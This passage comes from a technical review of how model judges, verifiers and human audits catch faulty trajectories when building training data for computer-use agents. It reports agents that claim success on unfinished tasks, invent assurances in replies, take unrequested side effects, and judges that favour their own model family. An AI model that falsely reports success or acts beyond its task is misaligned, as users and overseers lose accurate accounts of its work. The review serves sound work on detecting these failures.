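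Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all errors and was every judge's most common error. Judges seem to make this mistake because they rely more on text than on screenshots. Changing which screenshots they received moved average accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's thoughts and actions lowered it by 7 points and changed 23% of the verdicts. If an agent confidently reports success in its last message, the only evidence against it may be a small detail in a screenshot.

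Asking several judges to vote barely helps. In *OSReward*, the three best judges voting together scored about one point higher than the best judge alone, because they tended to be wrong about the same trajectories. Asking one judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict doesn't help much either. Andrade and colleagues found that on failed attempts at VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, a single verdict from their judge was right only 48% of the time. When each verdict is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority verdict tends to be wrong too.

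The price of a judge matters less for filtering fine-tuning data than for reinforcement learning. Judging the whole set with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or 10 cents per trajectory. *OSReward* calls this unaffordable at scale, which is fair for reinforcement learning, where there can be millions of verdicts. But for supervised fine-tuning, judging adds only about 10% to the cost of a trajectory that already costs a dollar.

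### How 85% agreement can hide many accepted failures

Developers often support a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. This figure combines the judge's performance on successes and failures:

agreement = s·r + (1 − s)(1 − f)

When most attempts succeed, the failures have little weight in a judge's rate of agreement with people. Suppose people label 70 of 100 attempts as successes and 30 as failures. A judge that accepts 69 of the successes and 14 of the failures agrees with people on 85 attempts (69 plus the 16 failures it rejects), even though it accepts 47% of the failures. On harder tasks, where only 30 of 100 attempts succeed, a judge with the same error rates would agree with people about 67% of the time, and more than half of the attempts it accepted would be failures.

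*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier tests, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time and WebJudge 85.7%. But in the paper's own tests, WebVoyager's judge marked at least 45% of failed attempts as successful, and WebJudge at least 22%.

Researchers often report Cohen's κ as well, which corrects for agreement by chance:

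κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall rates of "yes" but answered at random. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. But κ doesn't measure whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. The invented judge above accepts nearly half of all failures and still has a κ of 0.59. For training data, a developer needs to measure *f* directly, on attempts like those the teacher will make.

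### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published the Universal Verifier, which is Fara1.5's judge for live websites. One of their example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The attempt produced 14 screenshots.

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the attempt. Here the agent has to identify the face wash that a magazine ranks best, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the critical point but no further.
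2. A model rates every screenshot against every criterion, and the program keeps the most relevant ones for each. The magazine pages score highly for the first criterion, and the last screenshot for the third.
3. The verifier scores the attempt once from the text of the agent's actions and again with the selected screenshots. A difference between the two may mean that the agent made something up. In this case, it lost a point for copying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
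4. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested. In another attempt, the task was only to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent added the part to the cart.
5. The verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and then classifies any failures.

Writing the rubric first keeps the judge from being lenient by choosing criteria that the agent has already met. This tended to happen in early versions, where one model call both wrote the criteria and scored the attempt. Andrade and colleagues independently found that a similar change helps. When judges described what a good attempt would look like before seeing the agent's actions, the share of failures they caught rose from 64% to 78% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 87% for GPT-5.

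A judge may overlook the screenshot that matters if it receives all of them, and may never receive it if given only the last few. Selecting screenshots for each criterion addresses this problem but requires many more model calls. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls, though most can run at the same time and a smaller model can rate the screenshots' relevance.

The verifier returns two separate results. The outcome is a yes or no, while the process score measures how well the agent worked:

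process score = points earned / points available

The sum covers only the criteria that apply. For example, if a task allows ordinary blueberries when organic ones are unavailable, the criterion for ordinary blueberries counts only in that case. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall can get a full process score, even though the outcome is a failure.

The process score also doesn't penalize an agent repeatedly for one mistake. One task asked for the net worth of the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, which is one letter longer. It lost points for that choice but not for the next step, because it looked up Timberlake's net worth correctly. This helps diagnose errors, but an attempt can earn a decent process score and still give the user a wrong answer.

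### How well the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B. Their own experts labeled 140 attempts at tasks from Microsoft's benchmark WebTailBench, and outside annotators labeled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table compares the judges' verdicts on outcomes with the human labels.

| Judge and model | Failures accepted, internal set | Successes rejected, internal set | κ, internal set | Failures accepted, outside set | Successes rejected, outside set | κ, outside set |
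|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier accepts by far the fewest failed attempts, but it also rejects about a third of the successful ones. This is usually a good trade for training data, since a developer can pay for more attempts.

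The team attributes the improvement to the verifier's design rather than to a stronger model, but the table only partly supports this. On the internal set, switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 lowered its false-positive rate from 45% to 10%, so the newer model accounts for most of the drop. The switch also made that judge reject many more successes, a problem the Universal Verifier partly avoids. The design matters more on the outside set, where WebVoyager's judge still accepted 28% of failures with GPT-5.2.

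The 8% rate is a better guide than the 1% rate, which comes from the internal set. The expert who designed the verifier refined it over 32 experiments, using that set to measure progress. The set also has only about 60 failures (inferred from the published rates), so a single accepted failure would move the rate by more than 1.5 points.

Even if a verifier wrongly accepts only 8% of failed attempts, much of the data it accepts can be bad. Only about one in six attempts in the outside set succeeded, and the published scores imply that more than a third of the trajectories the verifier accepted there were failures. In the internal set, where over half of the attempts succeeded, almost none of the accepted trajectories were failures. GPT-5.4 succeeds much more often than Fara-7B, so the accepted data for Fara1.5 should be much cleaner. But GPT-5.4's failures may be subtler, and neither set includes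 any of them.

Fara1.5's admission rule requires a score of at least 0.8 out of 1, which seems to refer to the process score, since the outcome is only yes or no. The verifier's false-positive rate against human process labels was 4% on the internal set and 20% on the outside set. The near-zero false-positive rate for outcomes may therefore not describe the check that selected the training data.

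Rosset and colleagues also claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. When the outside annotators first judged each attempt, without seeing the verifier's verdict, κ was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators and 0.57 between two annotators. The annotators then read the verifier's reasons and changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, and κ with the verifier rose to 0.63. The 0.58 in the table is much closer to 0.63 than to 0.39, so it probably reflects verdicts that the verifier had influenced.

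The annotators may have been right to change their minds. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and the annotator approved, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. The team also rechecked 30 trajectories that the experts for *AgentRewardBench* had labeled successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. Because people miss details, their blind agreement with the verifier may understate its accuracy. But the experiment can't show whether the annotators changed their minds because the verifier was right or because its reasons were persuasive, since nobody showed them convincing reasons for a wrong verdict.

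The choice of judge also changes published scores. GPT-5 completes 90.6% of WebVoyager's tasks according to the benchmark's own judge, but 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, the figures are 74.6% and 37.9%.

### Looking inside the software

A recording may not contain the evidence a judge needs. If an agent edits a document and forgets to save it, the last screenshot can still look correct. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and the University of Hong Kong, lets the judge investigate the software after the agent has finished.

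VeriCUA first explores what is available, such as folders, databases and open windows, and then writes a list of requirements for the task. For each requirement, a model chooses checks that can read the machine's state but not change it, such as opening a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. The model can use the agent's claim to have finished as a hint about where to look, but never as proof.

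VeriCUA then combines the findings using fixed rules. A requirement is met if lasting evidence, such as a saved file, confirms it, and unmet if two separate checks contradict it. VeriCUA passes the attempt if all the necessary requirements are met, fails it if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains.

In one example, the task was to record one video on a phone. The agent recorded three clips and reported success. A judge that looked at the final screenshot accepted the attempt, as did a checking script that a model had written for the task. VeriCUA found the three clips in the phone's media store and rejected the attempt.

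Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard. The table shows the share of failures that each accepted.

| Benchmark | Judge with final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

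In these figures, an abstention counts as a rejection. That suits data selection, where a developer can leave out doubtful attempts. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA accepted 60% of the successful attempts.

ScienceBoard provides a measured example of the formula. The agent succeeded on only 23.7% of the tasks. VeriCUA accepted only 5.4% of the failures, but because failures were so common, they made up 23% of the attempts it accepted. On OSWorld, VeriCUA's true error rate is probably lower than the table suggests, because the team found that about 18 of its 28 apparent false positives were successes that the benchmark's script had wrongly marked as failures.

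VeriCUA's main limit is access, since it can't query a live site's database or inspect the machine when only a recording remains. It can examine a recording by going back through the frames and actions, but the gain is smaller. On WebArena recordings it was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the best alternative. It relied on a simple first judgment for the 23% of recordings in which it couldn't find enough evidence.

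### Mistakes that leave the final reply unchanged

Some judges read only the request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested what such judges miss, using a simulated customer-support desk where an agent looks up orders and issues refunds. If the agent issues a refund without the required eligibility check, its final message to the customer can be identical to the one for a correct refund. This agent works through commands rather than a screen, but the same problem applies to agents that use a screen.

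The experiment began with 100 correct runs from a fixed script. A program then made 300 faulty versions of such runs by changing one step in each. For four of the six kinds of fault, covering 200 runs, the final reply stayed the same word for word. The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model.

When it saw only the request and the reply, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. This looks like partial detection, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often. Mohammadi measures the difference,

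Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

which was zero for all four kinds. The judge could not have done better, since it received identical text for the faulty and correct runs. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

The step-by-step judge missed a different kind of error. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented assurance to its reply, such as that it had canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge caught only 9 of these, and 8 of the 9 had the same wording. It often confirmed that the steps were correct and approved the run without checking the reply against them.

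These faults are artificial, and real ones may be harder to spot. In 60 runs where Qwen2.5-14B itself acted as the agent, a set of rules found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The step-by-step judge caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that a program had inserted.

A judge of training data that checks only the agent's reply has the same weakness as a script that checks only the final state. Both would accept a trajectory in which the agent skipped a required confirmation.

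### When the solver and the judge come from the same family

Many pipelines use the same model or related models to carry out tasks and judge the results. NVIDIA's ProCUA uses Kimi-K2.5 for both. Fara1.5's solver is GPT-5.4, and the published Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2. As with GPT-4o in the Word pipeline, the judge could favor work that resembles its own or miss the same errors as the solver.

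Studies in neighboring fields provide direct evidence that model judges favor their own family. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of coding attempts, one by each model. In 18% of comparisons, each preferred the attempt from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the other's. Half of the bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer complaints, all four judges gave their own family the largest advantage.

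*GAUGE* (2026) tested whether a Claude judge favors Claude agents. It calculated how much higher the Claude judge scored Claude agents than a GPT judge did, then subtracted the same difference for other agents to remove the effect of one judge being more generous overall. The remaining bias was 0.75 points on a 7-point scale, though the ranking of the agents stayed much the same. This design would also suit computer-use agents.

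None of these studies tested whether a judge accepts more failed computer-use trajectories from its own model family than from another. In *VeriCUA*, judges running on Gemini 3 Flash assessed WebArena attempts by three models. The simplest judge correctly judged 83.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's own attempts and 76.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which gives no sign that the model was less accurate when judging its own work. But the agents may have failed in different ways, and overall accuracy doesn't measure how many failures the judge accepted.

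Andrade and colleagues tested GPT, Qwen and Llama judges on attempts by agents built on other models, and all of them accepted too many failures. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 36% of the failures. A developer who replaces a GPT judge with a Claude judge may remove some favoritism but won't solve this larger problem, because both judges tend to accept an agent's report of success.

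## What do human reviewers find in model-generated data?

A model judge may miss the same errors as the model it judges, so developers also have people check generated data. For *GUICourse*, a collection of training data for web and phone agents, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V screenshots of about 13,000 websites and asked for short instructions, each with the single action that would carry it out. They provided two versions of each screenshot, one unchanged and one with a numbered box around each element, so that GPT-4V could identify an element by its number instead of estimating its position. The team then checked about 400 of the results and found that only about 55% were correct.

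### Checking 78,000 items by hand

The team hired an annotation company to check the whole set, about 78,000 items, between November 2023 and January 2024. Annotators fixed simple mistakes, such as a wrong element number, and deleted items with deeper problems. About 67,000 items remained, and roughly 92% of them were correct.

The company's annotators checked every item, a company reviewer went over their work, and the researchers decided whether to accept it. For quality control, the researchers sampled 10% of the first batch of 7,548 items and 2% of the two later batches, which had 30,998 and 40,000 items. They also divided the batches into lots of 1,000 or 5,000. If accuracy in a lot fell below 90%, the annotators had to recheck the entire lot until it passed.

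A 2% sample is a weak test of a small lot. For a lot of 1,000, the sample contains only 20 items. If a fifth of the lot is wrong, the sample will still have two errors or fewer about 21% of the time. With 100 items from a lot of 5,000, a lot with the same error rate has less than a 1% chance of passing. Chen and colleagues don't report which sampling rate they used for each lot size.

Annotators earned 0.6 RMB per item, or about 47,000 RMB in total (roughly $6,600). At 40 seconds per item, the check took about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work for one person.

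In the same project, Chen and colleagues paid people 5 RMB to record a complete web task, which took about five minutes and averaged 7.9 steps. Each step therefore cost 0.63 RMB and took 38 seconds, so checking one of GPT-4V's actions cost almost as much as having a person record one. The comparison isn't exact, because the recorded tasks covered only 121 websites and a person in the middle of a task already knows what to do next. But it suggests that reviewing every action by hand uses up most of the money that generation saves.

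If 45% of the original items were wrong, the annotators started with about 35,000 faulty ones. They deleted about 11,500 items, and the final set's 8% error rate means about 5,400 faulty ones remain. If nearly all the deleted items were faulty, the annotators must have repaired about 18,000 others. Agents trained on the final set learn from the remaining 5,400 as if they were correct. The team also took about 1,400 test items from the reviewed set, so an agent that made no mistakes would probably score only about 92% on them.

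### What the errors look like

The table shows the main kinds of error. The font example comes from Wei and colleagues, and the others are illustrative.

| Error | Example | Treatment in the GPT-4V review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong element | The instruction asks for font size 20, but the action clicks 19 | Correct the element number |
| Wrong action name | The instruction is to type a city into a search box, but the action is to copy text | Correct the name |
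| Displaced boxes | Every box on the page is too low, so the one for "Add to cart" covers the delivery notice underneath | Delete the item |
| Unreasonable instruction | "Hover over the copyright notice" | Delete the item |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the action | The reasoning is to sort by price, but the action opens the color filter | Delete the item |

Chen and colleagues don't report how common each kind was. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give such figures in *UI-E2I-Synth* for a pipeline that makes grounding data. A program reads each element's type, text and position from the data behind the screen, and GPT-4o writes an instruction for that element. The authors checked 1,987 of these examples themselves while building a test set.

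| Part of the example | Serious errors | Slight errors |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 9.7%: contains no element that a user can operate | 24.1%: contains the right element, but the edges are off |
| Instruction | 17.3%: has nothing to do with any element | 7.9%: unclear or ambiguous |

The reviewers repaired the slight errors and removed the examples with serious ones, about 26% of the total, which left 1,477. The serious-error rates for boxes and instructions add up to 27%, so very few examples had serious errors in both. A reviewer who checked only the boxes would have missed most of the bad instructions.

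The two kinds of error also have different causes. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, so a better model could improve them, but the boxes came from the application's own data. *OmegaUse* (2026), a report on training a general-purpose agent, describes the same problem in six public grounding datasets with 1.66 million examples. Nearly 40% of the examples had substantial faults, especially where a program took the labels from a page's HTML or accessibility tree, because elements can appear on screen away from their recorded positions.

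Liu and colleagues trained their own model on about 9.5 million examples from the same pipeline, without this manual correction. If 26% of those were also unusable, that would be about 2.5 million examples. The real share is probably lower, because they chose the test examples to include more checkboxes, menus and other less common elements.

Estimates of the error rate depend heavily on what reviewers count. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) puts the share of faulty instructions in open grounding datasets at 23.3%. *OmegaUse* reports 40%, but its figure also includes misplaced boxes. *VenusBench-GD* (2025), a test of grounding on several platforms, found mistakes in earlier benchmarks even though annotators had already reviewed them. One common mistake is an instruction that fits several elements when only one counts as correct. A reviewer who confirms that the marked box fits the instruction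 can easily overlook another element that fits equally well.

### From correcting everything to checking a sample

As datasets grew, correcting every item became impractical. For *DeskForge*, Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues (2026) produced 1.2 million annotated desktop screens with 159.7 million elements. Checking every element once, at 40 seconds each, would take about 1.8 million hours. Developers now usually filter the data with programs and models, and have people estimate how many errors are left.

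Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write part of their data, 50,000 conversations about web pages, and had people score a random 500 question-answer pairs. The reviewers found 95% of the pairs helpful but only 81% accurate with roughly correct boxes. The team considered this good enough for training, although 81% would not have met the 90% threshold they set for actions.

Wei and colleagues used both approaches for ANCHOR. Human reviewers checked all 168 starting recordings, which was worth the effort because each led to about ten training trajectories. They checked only a random 100 of the 1,777 trajectories in the finished dataset, without seeing the model judge's verdicts.

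The reviewers agreed with the judge on 87 of the 100 trajectories. Since the judge had accepted all of them, this estimates its precision. Wei and colleagues call it accuracy, but the sample contains no rejected trajectories, so we can't tell from it how many good ones the judge rejected. They describe most of the 13 disagreements as minor, borderline cases.

DeskForge's data consists of annotated screens and single clicks, so it needed a different kind of audit. A program arranges real Linux applications on a desktop, clicks through them and records the elements on each screen. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, then writes an instruction for each click based on the screens before and after it. One person reviewed a random sample of the results, plus extra cases from selected groups.

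| What the reviewer checked | Random sample | Correct | With extra cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element annotations | 16,487 on 140 screens | 99.84% | 25,466 on 200 screens | 99.88% |
| Instructions | 180 | 97.8% | 300 | 94.7% |

The 97.8% is far above the 55% for GPT-4V, but better models explain only part of the difference. GPT-4V had to invent an instruction and choose the right element, while Qwen only had to describe a click that had already happened. The DeskForge pipeline also refined and filtered the instructions before the audit.

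The extra cases had a much higher error rate. The percentages imply that 176 of the 180 random instructions (98%) were sound, compared with 108 of the 120 extra ones (90%). Gurbuz and colleagues don't specify which groups the extra cases came from, but the error rate is clearly higher in some parts of the data than it is overall.

People still realigned shifted bounding boxes and rewrote ambiguous instructions by hand for *OmegaUse* in 2026. Manual correction makes sense for grounding data, where a reviewer can fix an example by moving a box. A wrong click in the middle of a trajectory is much harder to fix, because all the later screens depend on it.

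### What a sample of 100 can establish

Wei and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2% for their 87%. These figures match Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions:

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share in the sample (0.87), *n* is the sample size (100), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If this interval holds for the whole dataset, people would probably reject between about 140 and 370 of the 1,777 trajectories.

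A sample of 100 is enough to show that the data is much cleaner than GPT-4V's unreviewed labels, but it is too small to show whether a pipeline change has raised precision from 87% to 91%. A second sample of the same size could easily differ by that much by chance. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many reviews.

The same formula gives a range of 94.4% to 99.1% for DeskForge's instructions, so between about 1,700 and 11,000 of the 200,000 instructions used for training may be unsound.

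The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which matters for the element annotations. If a window's position is wrong, many boxes inside it may be wrong too, so 118 elements on one screen (the average in the random sample) provide less information than 118 elements from different screens. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of elements per screen and *ρ* measures how strongly errors on the same screen go together. If *ρ* were 0.1, the 16,487 elements would count as only about 1,300. The estimate would still be 99.84%, but with more uncertainty than such a large sample suggests.

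Overall accuracy can also be high when accuracy on difficult examples is much lower. In *WinDeskGround* (2026), a benchmark of Windows desktops with several open windows, three people checked 100 random examples and approved 99% of the boxes. A separate analysis by difficulty found that 99.0% of boxes were accurate on the simplest screens but only 79.6% on the hardest. The share of instructions with more than one valid target rose from 4.6% to 15.4%. A developer who cares about crowded screens would need to check a separate sample of them.

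### Rare harmful steps

A small audit will often miss a rare but serious mistake. For example, unauthorized steps appeared in 1.4% of GPT-5.4's flawed attempts on Online-Mind2Web and 0.2% of those on WebVoyager. A random sample of 100 flawed attempts would contain no unauthorized steps about 24% of the time at the higher rate and about 82% of the time at the lower rate.

If reviewers find no harmful step in a random sample of 100 trajectories, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 3%, or about 50 trajectories in ANCHOR's dataset. To show by random sampling that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 trajectories without finding a harmful step, which is more trajectories than ANCHOR produced. A targeted search for deletions, payments and sent messages would probably be more useful than a larger random sample.

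Reviewers also need to be asked to check for harm. For ANCHOR, they checked the starting recordings for side effects, but in the audit of 100 they judged only whether the task had succeeded. An agent could therefore pass the audit even if it changed an unrelated setting while completing its task.

### Missing elements and missing tasks

Most audits measure whether a dataset's annotations are correct and provide little information about what the dataset leaves out. For *ConClick* (2026), a study of grounding, two annotators inspected detected elements on 100 screenshots. *ConClick* states that its error count excludes elements the detector missed.

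Gurbuz and colleagues looked for missing annotations in a supplementary check. On 29 screens with 3,121 annotated elements, the reviewer found 30 more that should have been annotated, so about 1% of the elements were missing. That is roughly six times the share of wrong annotations in the main audit. The true figure may be higher, because the reviewer had already inspected these screens with their annotations and may have overlooked the same gaps again.

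Liu and colleagues accepted some gaps in their data by designing their program to keep only elements it could read reliably. This makes the examples more accurate, but elements with poor underlying data will be rare in training. A reviewer who sees only the finished examples has no reason to notice. Reviewers can also miss gaps in the tasks, because each trajectory can pass review even if the dataset contains no sold-out hotels or expired logins.

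### Long trajectories and disagreement

People agree well about single clicks. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a study of grounding errors, five annotators judged whether 196 instructions were unambiguous and agreed with a κ of 0.94. Trajectories are harder to judge because reviewers have to follow many screens and decide how strictly to read the task. Experts for AgentRewardBench agreed on about 89% of the trajectories they both labeled. Rosset and colleagues found a κ of only 0.53 to 0.57 on whether attempts at web tasks had succeeded, and 0.36 to 0.45 on how well the agent had worked.

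The reviewers in that study probably missed some failures at first, since they changed their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons. A failure may be visible in only one screenshot out of dozens, and reviewers have little reason to look for it when the attempt ends with a plausible result.

Agreement falls further when reviewers have to explain what went wrong. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), a study of agents that run on a user's own machine, two AI researchers labeled 185 attempts at OSWorld tasks. They agreed 87.6% of the time on whether any of the labels applied, but chose exactly the same labels for only 63.2% of the attempts. Developers who ask people to mark individual bad steps should therefore expect less consistent answers than if they asked only whether the attempt succeeded.

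The DeskForge audit had only one reviewer, so it could not measure this disagreement. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of phone agents, acknowledges the same limit. One person labeled the cause of each failure, so the study treats the labels as a reference for comparison rather than as definitive.

A confidence interval doesn't include reviewers' mistakes either. If reviewers never reject a good trajectory but miss a share *m* of the bad ones, the share they approve is

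a = p + (1 − p)m

where *p* is now the true share of good trajectories. Suppose the reviewers of ANCHOR's data missed one bad trajectory in five. Their 87% approval rate would then correspond to a true precision of about 84%. If they were instead too strict about borderline cases, the true figure would be higher than 87%. A larger sample wouldn't correct either error.

More detailed instructions may help reviewers agree. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, ten graduate students marked every requirement of a task as passed or failed and cited the steps that supported each label. A second person independently labeled 30% of the trajectories from three agents. The first and second reviewers agreed on whether the task was fully complete in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the agent, with a κ between 0.77 and 0.88. The tasks and agents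 differ from those in the study by Rosset and colleagues, so the detailed checklist may not be the only reason for the better agreement. The checklist also makes each review slower, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more trajectories and more reliable labels.

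## How do errors in the data become errors in the agent?

The student learns to reproduce errors that execution tests, model judges and human review fail to catch. Suppose 100 recordings pass through nearly the same screen, and in 10 of them the teacher clicks the wrong button. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the student to match these frequencies, so it gives the wrong button a probability of about 10%. The agent will then click that button about one time in ten if it samples its actions, but will avoid it if it always takes the most probable action.

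Scattered mistakes can cancel out. Mistakes do more damage when the teacher repeats them on most similar screens, or when the data contains few other examples of the situation.

| Fault in the data | Likely behavior of the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or wasteful steps | Repeats them | Measured: training without them raises success |
| Instruction doesn't match the recording | Guesses, or does a different task | Measured, on small tests |
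| Loops and detours | Works slowly and runs out of steps | Partly measured: effect on success, not on speed |
| False "done" | Stops early and reports success | Inferred |
| Invented personal details | Fills in forms with made-up information | Inferred |
| No impossible tasks | Keeps trying, or does something else instead | Inferred, with a measured parallel |

Even the experiments that measure these paths record how often an agent completes its tasks, but seldom whether it repeats the particular mistake in its training data.

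### Wrong steps in successful recordings

An attempt at a task can succeed and still contain many bad steps. In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI computer-use model attempt 1,326 web tasks 16 times each. GPT-4o judged about 13,300 of the roughly 21,000 attempts successful. o4-mini then compared each step with three alternatives and scored it from 0 to 10. Fewer than half of the steps in the successful attempts passed. Some failed only because they were wasteful, such as scrolling when the answer was already on the screen. The published version (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports 267,000 graded steps.

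Like the OpenCUA team, the researchers kept every step in the student's history but trained it to produce only the good ones:

L = −Σ mₙ log p(tₙ, aₙ | task, history, screen)

Here *tₙ* and *aₙ* are the thought and action at step *n*, and *mₙ* is 1 if the step scored above 5 and 0 otherwise.

They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all steps of the successful attempts and another on the good steps only. The table shows success rates over four runs of each task, with 95% confidence intervals.

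| Test | All steps | Good steps only | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 32.6% ± 3.5 | 43.4% ± 3.8 | 69.2% ± 3.4 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 14.8% ± 6.2 | 17.2% ± 4.6 | 50.3% ± 8.5 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 12.3% ± 3.9 | 17.0% ± 5.7 | 48.5% ± 6.3 |

The gain on WebVoyager is clear, but the confidence intervals overlap on the other two tests. A second experiment with newly collected recordings gave gains of 8 to 12 points on all three, though without intervals. More data can't explain the improvement, because the filtered set was about half the size of the full one. GPT-4o both selected the recordings and judged the tests, but any bias probably helped both students about equally, since both learned from recordings it had accepted.

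Other runs varied the cutoff but kept the number of training steps the same. Dropping only the lowest-scoring steps gave 29.7% on WebVoyager, no better than using everything. A cutoff of 4 gave 40.2%, and stricter cutoffs gave between 41.3% and 43.3%. Removing clearly poor steps therefore seems to matter much more than keeping only the best.

The team graded 100 steps by hand and rejected 11 of the 47 that the o4-mini filter had accepted. Close to a quarter of the filtered steps may therefore be faulty, but training on them still improved the student.

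Written reasoning may make bad steps more harmful. OpenAI's model didn't reveal its reasoning, so He and colleagues had o4-mini write a thought for every action. They warned o4-mini in the prompt that some actions might be wrong, but told it to justify each one anyway. A student model trained on all the steps therefore also learns plausible arguments for wrong actions.

Reasoning had mixed effects even on the good steps. On Mind2Web-Live, adding it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt from 23.0% to 17.0%, but raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts from 28.4% to 38.6%. The agent could solve more of the tasks but did so less consistently. This looks more like lower reliability, although the team interprets it as greater reliability.

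### Instructions that don't match the recording

Many apps have identical plus icons that do different things on different screens. If a model writes an instruction for a recording and leaves out which screen the agent was on, the student can't tell from the instruction why the agent tapped one icon and not the other, so it can only learn to guess.

Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HATS*, a pipeline for phone and web agents, look for such gaps by replaying the instruction. A model describes a recording, and an agent then follows the description from the same starting screen. The program calculates what share of the original actions the replay reproduced:

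R = matching original actions / all original actions

If *R* is below 0.7, a model adds the missing context and the agent tries again. A successful replay enters the dataset with the corrected instruction, so the recorded actions come from an agent that was following that instruction. The pipeline discards tasks it can't repair.

The team trained agents on data from different numbers of repair rounds and tested them on a subset of AndroidWorld:

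| Repair rounds | Original actions reproduced, on average | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 16.0% |
| 1 | 19% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 29% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 40% | 23.1% |

Better matches coincided with better agents, although the first round improved neither. The full benchmark has only 116 tasks, so the 7-point gain amounts to eight tasks at most. A low *R* can also result from the agent failing or taking another route, rather than from an unclear instruction.

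The complete HATS system also steers exploration toward ambiguous actions. Agents trained on 1,000 of its trajectories scored 22.6% to 24.4% on AndroidWorld, while agents trained on OS-Genesis data scored 11.3% to 14.8% in the same tests. OS-Genesis had reported about 17% for two of the same base models, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

*SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) repairs both the task and the trajectory. While GPT-4.1 attempts a task, the program checks for three problems: the website lacks something the task mentions, the task omits a necessary detail, or the agent is stuck. GPT-4.1 then rewrites the task to fit what it has found. This makes the task possible, but the earlier steps were taken for the old task. After the attempt, GPT-4.1 reviews the whole trajectory and deletes steps that don't serve the final task. It made deletions in about 39% of the trajectories.

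The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four versions of the data and tested it on WebArena. The task counts are inferred from the percentages.

| Repairs | Success rate | Tasks completed, of 226 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 36 |
| Trajectory only | 15.9% | 36 |
| Task only | 16.8% | 38 |
| Both | 20.8% | 47 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the repairs reinforce each other. This makes sense, because rewriting a task leaves behind steps that the second repair can delete. But a difference of 11 tasks in a single comparison could be partly due to chance.

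The repairs changed the recordings much more than they changed the agent. GPT-4.1 judged that 47.4% of the recordings completed their task without task repair, and 96.5% with both repairs. The 96.5% is probably too high. Trajectory repair alone cut the share judged to have failed from 17.0% to 3.5%, even though it discarded almost no recordings and never returned to the website. Deleting steps can't finish an unfinished task, so GPT-4.1's judgments probably changed partly because the recordings were tidier.

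### Loops and detours

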